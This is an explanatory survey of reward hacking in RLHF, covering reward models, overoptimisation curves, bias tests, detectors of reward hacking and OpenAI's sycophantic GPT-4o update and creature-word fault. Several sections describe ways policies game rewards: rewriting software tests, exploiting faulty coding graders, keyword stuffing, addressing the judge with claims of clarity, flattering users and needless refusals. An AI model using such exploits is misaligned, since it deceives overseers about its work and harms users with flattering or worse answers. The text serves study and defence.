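# Repairing Exploited Reward Specifications in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback

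## What is a reward specification, and what counts as repairing it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. Developers use it for qualities that nobody knows how to write as a formula, such as helpfulness, tact or the right amount of caution. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and training then makes the language model more likely to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Researchers first tried RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games, and it became famous with ChatGPT. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes it as one of several stages that now turn a raw text predictor into an assistant.

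Developers can only estimate the true reward, which is what they really want, so they train the model to increase a stand-in called the proxy reward. Where the two differ, the policy (the model in training, seen as a rule for choosing outputs) can, and often does, earn a higher score without giving better answers. Researchers call learning this behaviour reward hacking. A developer who announces a fix may mean several quite different things, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of how the score is produced.

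### One round of training

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, documented a full round of reinforcement learning from human feedback for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. Current pipelines have many more stages, but this is still the textbook example. To get a starting model, the team took GPT-3, which only continued whatever text it received, and taught it to answer requests by imitating answers that people had written.

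About 40 contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts from best to worst. Ranking four answers yields six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36. Any two contractors agreed about 73% of the time.

The comparisons serve to fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If answer A has score $r_A$ and answer B has score $r_B$, then

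$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, and the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning the comparison. A difference of 3 would give 95%, and equal scores give 50%. Only the difference counts, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%.

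Fitting means adjusting the reward model to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the chosen answer. In the example, a labeller who picks A produces a loss of 0.31, while one who picks B produces a loss of 1.31 and so a much stronger push to narrow the gap between the two scores. When Ouyang and colleagues tested their reward models on separate groups of labellers, the models predicted the choices of labellers they had learned from 72.4% of the time and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time. This is respectable, since it is close to how often one labeller agrees with another, but it leaves plenty of room for systematic error.

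Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) point out in *RLHF Deciphered* that the procedure assumes both that a single numerical reward underlies people's choices and that a neural network can approximate it from limited feedback. They also note that reward models assign inaccurate scores to inputs unlike those in their training data. This inaccuracy matters more because the last step of the round changes the sort of answer the policy produces.

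In that step the policy writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards whatever scored well. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer drawn from the policy $\pi$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the starting model. The term after the minus sign is the KL penalty, which grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of the starting model. For a single answer, the penalty is $\beta$ times the natural logarithm of how many times likelier the answer has become. If the policy gives an answer 20 times as often as the starting model did, the logarithm is about 3, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is about 0.3 points of reward. Ouyang and colleagues included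 the penalty to restrain overoptimisation, which is training past the point where further gains in proxy reward reduce true reward. They also noted that developers can repeat the cycle by collecting new comparisons and training a new reward model and a new policy.

### The layers of a specification

The reward specification is better understood as everything that determines the training score than as the reward model alone. It includes the instructions to labellers, the comparisons they produce, and any scoring that involves no labellers. Lambert describes how the final stage of training DeepSeek R1, a model built for mathematical and other reasoning, combined automatically checked problems with reward models based on preferences. When a pipeline has several signals, someone has to decide how much weight to give each one.

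A loophole is a fault in any of these layers that lets the proxy reward rise when the true reward does not. An exploit is behaviour that uses a loophole.

Labelling instructions can leave gaps for labellers to fill. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) describe an OpenAI experiment in which some annotators ranking answers to messages about self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number. A policy can earn that reward by giving the number to everyone, including people in countries where it is useless. Developers can also knowingly write instructions that depart from their aims. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to put helpfulness first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about".

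Preference data can be biased even when every labeller follows the instructions. Lambert gives the example of comparisons that favour supportive or confident answers over accurate ones, which teach a policy to agree with the user. The reward model then adds errors that no labeller made, such as giving high scores to rare tokens (uncommon words or fragments of words), which a policy can exploit by repeating them. *HARVE* (2026), a paper on making reward models harder to fool, lists less obvious cases from legal work: invented court cases, Latin maxims without substance, and disclaimers in place of an answer.

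A rubric is a written list of criteria that a model uses to score an answer. A criterion that gives credit for mentioning the expected terms rewards keyword stuffing, whether or not the answer explains anything. Keyword stuffing is one of 33 ways of cheating in a set of answers that *U-Space* (2026) used to test whether a model's internal activity reveals such cheating. Graders, the models or programs that score outputs automatically, can also be exploited. In an example from the same set, a language model rated how clearly an answer explained a complex concept, and the cheating answer included a sentence telling the judge how straightforward its language was. For graders that are programs, the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists policies that rewrite the software tests meant to check their code. It adds that a checker that looks only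 at final answers gives a fabricated argument the same score as a valid one.

That leaves the weights. Mu and colleagues compute a total reward by adding weighted rule scores to the output of a reward model that measures only helpfulness:

$$R_{\mathrm{tot}} = R_{\mathrm{rm}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i$$

Each $\phi_i$ is a feature of the answer, such as the probability, estimated by another language model, that the answer contains a refusal. Suppose the helpfulness model scores a dangerous answer three points above a refusal, and the rules subtract only two. Each signal is correct about what it measures, but the dangerous answer still scores one point higher in total. To avoid this, Mu and colleagues fitted the weights to artificial examples whose correct order they knew in advance, and then evaluated the combined reward.

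### The boat that did not finish

The best-known example involves no human feedback. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players understand the aim as finishing the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, and OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the aim. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its loop to their reappearance. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored 20% higher on average than human players, without having to finish the course.

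The loophole here is that targets reappear and give more reward even if the boat makes no progress round the course, and the exploit is circling to hit them repeatedly. DeepMind (2020) explains this as a failure of reward shaping, the practice of giving small rewards on the way to a goal so that an agent learns faster. Such rewards can change which behaviour is best unless they are "potential-based", which roughly means that the agent gains reward when a quantity such as distance along the course goes up and loses it when that quantity goes down. A boat that returns to where it started would then gain no net reward from the trip.

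Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They prove that, over the full range of possible policies, this holds only if one of the two rewards is constant, and a constant reward is useless as a guide. Any proxy worth training on is therefore hackable in principle, so a repair has to aim for less than a specification with no loopholes.

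*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical test: a policy is reward hacking if, after training on the proxy, it earns less true reward than some base policy did. The boat counts as reward hacking under this test if the base policy is typical human play. The test is rather lenient for chatbots, because a model that learns to pad its answers but still answers better than the starting model would not count as reward hacking, even though the reward for padding would remain a loophole.

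### Repair, limitation and suppression

OpenAI suggested human feedback, perhaps only a very small amount, as one remedy for the boat's behavior. RLHF in that sense descends from earlier attempts to repair reward specifications, and it has loopholes of its own.

Suppose a reward model scores a padded version of any answer one point higher than the plain version. The developer can change the specification, for example by collecting comparisons in which labellers reject padding and refitting the reward model on them. If padded versions then no longer score higher, the change is a repair, because the fault no longer earns a reward. A patch is any change aimed at one known exploit. Some patches are repairs, while others cover only the examples the developers had seen.

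The developer can instead leave the reward alone and limit how hard training optimises it, by stopping earlier or by raising $\beta$. The exact solution to the objective given above multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales, so an extra point of reward multiplies the odds of the padded version over the plain one by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$ that factor is about 22,000. With $\beta = 1$ it is only 2.7, but padding is still more common than it was before training. Raising $\beta$ also holds back every real improvement worth a point to the same degree. Although $\beta$ is part of the training objective, changing it counts as limitation rather than a change to the specification, because the KL penalty contains no information about what the developers want. It penalises a surprising good answer as much as a surprising bad one.

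The developer can also suppress the behaviour after training with an instruction in the system prompt, which is text that an operator places ahead of the conversation. Lambert mentions using system prompts "to patch behaviors". A line telling the model to be brief takes effect at once, whereas relabelling, as Mu and colleagues note, is slow and expensive. An operator whose model is behaving embarrassingly in public may well be right to start with a system prompt. But the instruction doesn't change the reward, so the next training run will reward padding again.

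Strictly speaking, only the change to the specification is a repair. The distinction also helps with diagnosis, because some faults that seem to come from the reward come partly from elsewhere. Lambert cites chat models from 2023 that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, a routine way to stop a program. He attributes such refusals partly to deployment settings such as the system prompt, so a developer who changed only the preference data would have missed part of the cause.

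### Convergence, displacement and drift

A specification usually goes through many revisions, and three words describe where a series of them can lead. Convergence means that successive revisions leave fewer and smaller exploits, and that the true reward levels off near its best value. (Engineers also say that a single training run has converged when its score stops improving, which is a different matter.)

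Displacement happens when closing one exploit leads the model to adopt a different one. The model doesn't have to intend this. If padding was the easiest way to raise the score and no longer works, the next easiest way becomes the best one available, perhaps giving a wrong answer in a confident tone.

Drift means that successive revisions move the specification away from what its designers meant. For example, developers might deduct points for length, find that the policy now leaves out warnings that patients need, and then add points for warnings. Each revision addresses a real complaint, but together they reward curt answers full of caveats, which nobody wanted.

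Developers have difficulty telling these apart because they count only the exploits they find. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that policies and the models that evaluate them adapt to each other during training and often end up with the same blind spots. If they are right, the number of known exploits could fall towards zero while the answers get no better, and developers could detect this only with an estimate of the true reward that does not rely on the same evaluators.

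## How do developers find the loophole?

An independent estimate of the true reward is also the simplest way to discover that a loophole exists. A developer can plot it next to the proxy reward during training. If the proxy keeps rising while the estimate stalls or falls, the policy is probably exploiting something. Fresh human ratings would make a good estimate, but following a policy through a whole training run takes many ratings. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023), this expense is why researchers had often seen the effect without measuring it carefully.

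### The overoptimisation curve

Their way round the expense, which they first published in 2022, was to simulate the human. A gold reward model, standing in for the true reward, supplied all the preference labels. The team trained proxy reward models on those labels, trained policies against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model, which can rate any number of answers cheaply. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed a simple curve:

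$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

Here $R$ is the gain in true reward over the starting model, and $d$ is the square root of the KL distance that the KL penalty is based on. The constant $a$ sets how steeply the gain rises at first, and $b$ sets how soon it stops rising. The slope of the curve is $a - b - b\ln d$, which reaches zero at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$.

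If $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the gain peaks at 1.36 when $d = e$, or about 2.7, which is a KL distance of about 7.4. Most of the benefit comes early, since the gain is already 1.0 at $d = 1$. It falls to 0.98 by $d = 5$ and to zero by about $d = 7.4$. A developer who watched only the proxy would have no reason to stop at any of these points.

Wang and colleagues attribute the downturn to the weakness of reward models on unfamiliar inputs. In their account, superficial features come to dominate the score as optimisation leads the policy to produce outputs that are unfamiliar to the reward model.

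Gao and colleagues also found that adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score a policy could reach at a given KL distance, but did not measurably improve the gold score at that distance. The penalty could still keep a policy in their set-up from moving too far from its starting point. Larger policies gained less from the optimisation than smaller ones, and the gold score peaked at about the same KL distance for both.

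The same shape appears with direct alignment algorithms, which adjust the policy directly from the comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the formula to them, using GPT-4's judgements of which answer was better in place of a gold model. The fit had half the error of a quadratic curve. The formula's constants depend on the sizes of the reward model and its dataset, so a developer has to measure the peak rather than look it up. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that earlier work mostly took the proxy as given, and treats the amount of preference data and the distance the policy moves as two separate budgets.

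Outside a simulation there is no gold model, so the method is only as good as the measure that replaces it. Even with a perfect measure, a falling curve indicates that something is wrong but doesn't identify the behaviour responsible.

### Pairs that differ in one feature

Testing the reward model by itself can narrow this down, and it needs no policy at all. The tester prepares two answers that differ in a single feature, such as length, and checks whether the score changes when it shouldn't. (OpenAI's comparison of outputs with and without creature words, which the next section covers, belongs to the same family.)

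In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on five openly available reward models. Three came from the company Skywork, which had used the same training pipeline on different base models. The fourth came from the research institute AllenAI, and the fifth was a 2023 model built on the language model DeBERTa. The four newer models were near the top of RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark for reward models, with Skywork-Llama-8B in first place.

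The test for length bias used grade-school mathematics problems, each with three answers: a wrong one, a correct one of similar length (171 words on average), and a correct one that a language model had padded to 477 words. A reward model with no length bias should pick the correct answer over the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded.

The researchers also tested hedging by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of an answer. To test sycophancy, they had the user suggest a wrong answer, and counted only questions that the reward model got right when the user suggested nothing.

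| Reward model | Picks correct answer, concise | Picks correct answer, padded | Accuracy lost when the correct answer hedges | Sides with the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 24% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58% |
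| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 31% |

The DeBERTa model favors long answers. It cannot tell right from wrong at normal length, and it does well on the padded answers only because the longer answer is the correct one. The newer models, whose developers curated the training data to remove this preference, give lower scores to correct answers when they are wordy. AllenAI's model loses 25 points of accuracy this way. This looks like an overcorrection, and a policy trained on such a model could learn to leave out explanation.

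The matched pairs call for some caution because the rewriting prompt asked for extra explanation and context, so the padded answers differ from the plain ones in more than length. They are still more informative than a correlation across mixed answers. On RewardBench 2 as a whole, all four newer models gave higher scores to longer answers, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47, but these correlations can't show whether the models favor length or the longer answers are better. The matched pairs help because they hold correctness fixed.

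Nearly every combination of model and dataset showed a preference for direct answers over hedged ones. On multiple-choice mathematics, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred a hedged correct answer to a direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time. When both answers were wrong, it preferred the hedged one in fewer than 1% of cases, although a sensible reader would prefer it. The clearest exception was AllenAI's model, which favoured the hedged wrong answer 63% of the time on a set of general-knowledge questions.

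Fein and colleagues also report two biases that nobody had described in this form in reward models. One is sensitivity to the position of the correct option when a question lists its options in a sentence. Moving the correct option from last place to first changed Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy by 24 points on mathematics but had no effect on another dataset. DeBERTa was 37 points more accurate on mathematics when the correct option came last, while the other four models favoured the first option.

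The second new bias concerns the writing style of particular language models. For each of ten models, the researchers measured how much more likely an answer was under that model than under the rest of the group, and correlated the result with the reward. The correlation averaged only about 0.1 in absolute size across the ten, but it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual models, which is roughly 4% to 16% of the variation in how a reward model ranks answers. The effect is small, but it was as strong in the best reward models as in the oldest one.

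Fein and colleagues also removed some of these biases, as a later section describes. Their method for finding loopholes requires someone to suspect a feature and be able to vary it, and it works best where answers can be checked as right or wrong. It also tests only the reward model. Fein and colleagues did not examine how far policies pick up these biases in training, so a policy might or might not exploit each loophole.

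### Reading the training logs

Once training has begun, the logs contain thousands of outputs with their scores. If an exploit spreads through the policy, later outputs should show a pattern that was absent from early ones. But it is hard to check whether a detector has correctly identified when the exploit began, since nobody knows the true starting point in an ordinary run.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by planting the loophole themselves. Their environment, CHERRL, uses a language model as a judge that scores answers against a rubric. A second judge looks for one chosen feature and adds a bonus when it finds it:

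$$J_{\mathrm{biased}} = J_{\mathrm{clean}} + 0.5\, b, \qquad b \in \{0, 1\}$$

The policy, Qwen3-4B, is a four-billion-parameter model that trains on the biased score while the researchers separately record the clean one. They planted one of four features in each run: certain words, a warm or polite tone, praise for the answer itself, or a rigid three-part format. They used each feature in two kinds of task, instruction following (VerInstruct) and medical questions (HealthBench), for a total of eight runs.

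The team dated the start of the exploit by requiring two conditions to hold together. The average gap between the biased and clean scores had to exceed a threshold of about 0.1, and the feature had to appear in about 15% to 30% of the highest-scoring outputs. Because the bonus is either 0.5 or nothing, an average gap of 0.1 means that one output in five earns it. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds, took the most common result as the reference, and used the full range to measure uncertainty.

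| Task and planted feature | Exploit begins at step (range) | Detector's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 |
| HealthBench, words | 91 (91–95) | 86 |
| VerInstruct, words | 116 (115–161) | 132 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 (301–443) | 383 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 |
| VerInstruct, tone | never | not tested |
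| HealthBench, format | never | not tested |

The number of steps the policy took to exploit the feature varied widely, even though the bonus was the same size in every run. Wang, Hao and colleagues attribute this to how often the feature already accompanied good answers. For the first 60 steps, they divided the odds of finding the feature in a successful answer by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one. For self-praise this ratio was 0.53 and 0.57, meaning the feature was less common in successful answers, and the policy took more than 450 steps to exploit it. For the other features the ratio was between 0.86 and 1.09. A feature that tends to occur in good answers gets reinforced along with them, which gives the policy a head start. This explanation is plausible, but six runs are limited evidence for it.

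A larger bonus also makes the exploit appear sooner. With the planted words on HealthBench, a bonus of 0.3 delayed the exploit to step 133, and a bonus of 1.0 brought it forward to step 70. Once the policy has found an exploit, its ability to produce the rewarded feature limits how fast the exploit spreads. When asked outright, Qwen3-4B produced the three-part format only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features, and the format exploit was the one that spread slowly.

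Training on medical questions with the self-praise bonus lowered the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training on the clean score raised it to 47.4. The policies that exploited words and tone still improved slightly, to 44.4 and 43.2. Under the lenient test from *Correlated Proxies*, those two would not count as reward hacking, even though the loophole prevented much of the improvement that clean training would have brought.

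The detector, RHDA, is a language-model agent that reads the logs after training. It receives the prompts, outputs, rubrics, step numbers and overall scores, but not the clean score or any hint of the planted feature. It compares early outputs with late ones and guesses what has changed. It then counts how often the suspected behavior occurs at various steps and searches more finely around the point where the count begins to rise.

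The better version of the agent placed the start of the exploit inside the reference range in four of the six runs and missed by five or six steps in the other two. Each run cost about five cents. A general coding agent using the same language model was less accurate, with a total error of 198 steps against RHDA's 120. Two simpler monitors, which judged a few samples at each of 16 fixed steps in isolation, raised no alarm in three of the six runs. Comparison over time seems to explain the difference. In an early trial with another language model, the agent inspected little besides the first and last checkpoints and put the start of an exploit at step 631, when it had begun around step 116.

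RHDA was better at identifying when an exploit began than what it was. It described the polite closings in the HealthBench tone run as padding with "meta-commentary", and it classified the planted words on HealthBench as length inflation, though it cited the right phrase as evidence. A developer who responded with a length penalty would have fixed the wrong problem. The evaluation also didn't measure false alarms, because all six runs contained an exploit. It left out the two runs in which the policy never found one, which would have been a natural control. Developers with hundreds of healthy runs to check would want to know the false-alarm rate first.

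### Inferring the reward from behaviour

Sometimes there are no logs to read, as when an outside auditor has only the finished model and its predecessor. The exact solution to the RLHF objective, which turns rewards into changes in probability, offers a way in, because it also runs backwards. For two answers A and B to the same prompt,

$$r_A - r_B = \beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)} - \ln\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\right]$$

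So if training has made A more common relative to B, A must have earned the higher reward.

*IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) builds a detector on this relation. For each prompt, the researchers collect one answer from the model after RLHF and four from the model before it, and train a network to pick out the post-RLHF answer. To succeed, the network has to give high scores to whatever RLHF made more common, so its scores serve as a reconstruction of the reward. The researchers acknowledge that many different rewards can produce the same policy, so they aim for a reward that explains the change in behaviour and don't claim to recover the original.

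They checked the reconstruction by applying it to models whose reward they knew. Across five known reward models, the rank correlation between true and reconstructed scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. In the top-scoring tenth of answers, where exploits are most likely, the true and reconstructed scores agreed on about nine in ten answers.

The reconstructed reward is a single number, so the next step uses a network called a sparse autoencoder to break it into parts that a person can inspect. The autoencoder rewrites another network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature contributes to the score in proportion to its activity, and these contributions add up to the total. The researchers then compute each feature's average contribution on a small set of answers known to exploit the reward. They flag a feature if it raises the score and its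 average contribution is more than two standard deviations above normal. The flagged features' combined contribution to a new answer's score measures how suspicious that answer is.

Beigi and colleagues tested this on three kinds of exploit: a synthetic one, padding, and needless refusals. For padding, the method flagged 22 features, which fell into four groups: elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and list-like filler. When one exploiting answer and one ordinary answer were picked at random, the combined score ranked the exploiting one higher 91% of the time for the synthetic exploit, 88% for padding and 86% for needless refusals. The proxy reward did so 68% to 72% of the time. Simple rules written for each exploit did reasonably well on padding, at 79%, but poorly on the other two.

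The abstract also gives a precision above 90%. That may hold at a strict cut-off, but the results give an average precision of 78% to 84% over all cut-offs, so catching most of the exploiting answers would mean more false alarms than the abstract's figure suggests.

Any method that starts from behaviour can also miss loopholes that the policy hasn't exploited. In two runs of the CHERRL experiment, the reward contained a loophole that the policy never found. The policy's behaviour would show no sign of it, so a reconstruction could miss it, even though a longer run or a more capable policy might still find it later.

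### Searching before training

A developer can look for unused loopholes before training starts by asking a model to find them. This is easiest for coding tasks, where a grader runs tests on the submitted program and a successful cheat is fairly easy to confirm. A later section covers how developers use similar searches to screen tasks.

For *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI wrote about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own faulty grader, and there is one secure grader for comparison. Some exploits are trivial, such as inserting a particular string as a comment. One of the harder ones involves a grader that computes the expected answers from the same inputs it passes to the submitted program, so the program can change the inputs to cases with known answers. A submission that passes the faulty grader but fails the secure one has probably used an exploit.

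The group wanted to watch exploits emerge during reinforcement learning, using Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but few emerged unless the prompt told the models to look for them. Some of the differences between the two graders' results came from buggy programs that weren't attempts to exploit the grader but still passed a weak set of tests. The group counts these as spurious hacks, but they are loopholes too, because the grader rewards code that doesn't work.

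They then fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 of the exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When prompted for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the exploits in the unseen types. When not prompted for them, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, and Qwen in under 5%.

So a model that behaves honestly in ordinary tests may still be able to cheat, and a developer who wants to know what a grader allows should explicitly ask for exploits. But the search missed about two thirds of the exploits, even though EleutherAI had put hints in the problem descriptions, disguised as specifications or error messages, so that a solver could in principle deduce each one. Real graders come with no such hints, and developers often have no secure version of the grader to confirm a suspected exploit. Newer models would presumably find more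 exploits, but the policy in training would be more capable too.

### Faults nobody has thought to measure

All of these methods work best on faults that somebody already has in mind. For example, researchers had known for years that language models favour options based on their position in a list, and the DeBERTa reward model had been public since 2023. But according to Fein and colleagues, nobody had studied this position bias in reward models until they built the pairs for it. Beigi and colleagues write that their method discovered the signs of each exploit without being told what to look for, but someone first had to supply about 100 to 500 examples of that exploit. They concede that this limits the method on hacks nobody has anticipated.

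RHDA is a partial exception because it detected, without prompting, that one policy had begun to fill its answers with the word "empower". But a repeated word is easy to count. If a policy had become slightly worse at medical reasoning in a way its judge happened to reward, there would be no phrase to search for.

Checking a policy against an independent measure requires no theory about the exploit, but the result depends on which measure the developer chooses. Wang, Hao and colleagues also scored their policies on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which a language model compares pairs of answers. The policy that had learned self-praise on instruction-following tasks scored 10.5, and the one trained on the clean reward scored 8.5. On a benchmark of instruction following, the same two policies scored 23.7 and 33.3. A developer who had chosen Arena-Hard as the independent measure would therefore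 have concluded that the self-praising policy was better. The researchers suspect that the Arena-Hard judge shares some of the preferences that the exploits appeal to.

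## How did OpenAI trace and repair two faults in ChatGPT's rewards?

OpenAI had the same problem with an update to ChatGPT in April 2025. It had relied partly on whether users liked the answers, both to train the update and to test it. Users liked the answers, but the update flattered people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. A year later, OpenAI described a second fault, which had led its models to mention goblins and other creatures for no good reason.

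Both accounts come from OpenAI, and nobody outside the company can inspect the reward signals or count words across all of ChatGPT's traffic. The accounts are credible because they are embarrassing to OpenAI, but the company chose which figures to publish.

### The flattering update

The model was GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model complimented people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Researchers call all of these behaviours sycophancy.

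OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching it in May 2024. For each one, staff tested many small changes to training separately and then combined them in a single model. The April changes concerned user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of its users and fresher data, among other things. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

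In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial individually, but together they weakened the influence of the "primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI doesn't explain what that signal measures.

A team that tests each change separately can miss a fault in the reward weights, because changes that are harmless alone can be harmful together, even if their effects simply add. Suppose the total reward puts a flattering answer 0.4 points below a candid one, and three changes each raise the flattering answer's relative score by 0.2. With any one change, the flattering answer is still 0.2 points behind and training continues to favour candour, but with all three it is 0.2 points ahead. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published its weights.

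OpenAI suspects the thumbs signal in particular, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports similar evidence from a 2026 study in *Science*, led by Myra Cheng and Dan Jurafsky, with 2,405 participants. A single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to apologise or repair a conflict, yet they preferred the sycophantic models. A thumbs-up from such a user would therefore reward sycophancy despite its harmful effects.

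But the preference seems to have a limit. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make economic and social choices, some after talking to a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported what the person was already inclined to do. When the researchers prompted the chatbot to be more sycophantic, the gap grew to 59 points, and people found the chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to the level of validation people like best.

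That would fit the April episode well. If a little flattery earns approval and a lot annoys people, a policy that learns "more agreeable is better" from mild cases will overshoot. The public backlash suggests that many users found ChatGPT too flattering. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were making decisions for an experiment, and someone who asks ChatGPT about a quarrel with a partner may want more validation than the participants did.

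### Why the update passed its tests

OpenAI checked each new version in several ways. Its offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and chat, generally looked good. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but the launch process did not yet include a test for sycophancy.

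OpenAI then ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model. It judges such tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Thumbs ratings are the same kind of data that the update had added to the reward, so a model that had learned to collect thumbs-ups would do well on them whether or not its advice was good. The A/B test could therefore hardly serve as an independent estimate of the true reward.

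The doubts came from OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each model before launch. Some of them thought that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to this vague unease and launched the model. It later called this the wrong decision.

The mistake is easy to see in hindsight, but testers probably feel that something is slightly off with many models that turn out fine, and OpenAI gives no figures on how often their doubts prove right. Still, their check was the only one without a fixed list of things to measure, so it had a chance of catching a fault that nobody had written a test for.

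### Withdrawing the update

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, and the full rollback took about 24 hours.

The rollback replaced the faulty policy but could not by itself prevent a recurrence, because the next update might have used the same mixture of rewards. In its first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It said it was revising how it collected and used feedback, to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, and would refine its training techniques to steer the model away from sycophancy. These changes would alter the specification. OpenAI does not give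 the new weights in either account, or explain what happened to the thumbs signal.

The software developer Simon Willison called the first statement "relatively thin" and welcomed the second, which he compared to a good post-mortem of an outage. The second is far more detailed, but it is mostly about how the fault got through, and the changes it announces are to launch review. OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unreliable personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the doubts are qualitative and A/B results look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the launch process, give more weight to interactive testing, and describe known limitations when it announces small updates. In some cases, volunteers would try a model before its general release.

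These measures make it likelier that OpenAI catches the next flattering model. They don't make training less likely to produce one.

### Goblins

The first statement also included a plan to let users choose from several default personalities, since a single one could not suit 500 million weekly users. The second fault began with a personality called "Nerdy" that ChatGPT later offered.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear signs of the problem to November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI was checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" and asked for those words to be included. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. An occasional "little goblin" in a metaphor was harmless, and OpenAI did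 not find the increases especially alarming.

Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, a few months later, and this time OpenAI looked at where they occurred. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", nearly 80 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. If the model had picked up an internet trend, the mentions would have been spread more evenly.

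The personality's system prompt was partly responsible, because it told the model to be playful and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". But mentions had been growing from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that something in training was amplifying them. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. It tended to score outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI examined.

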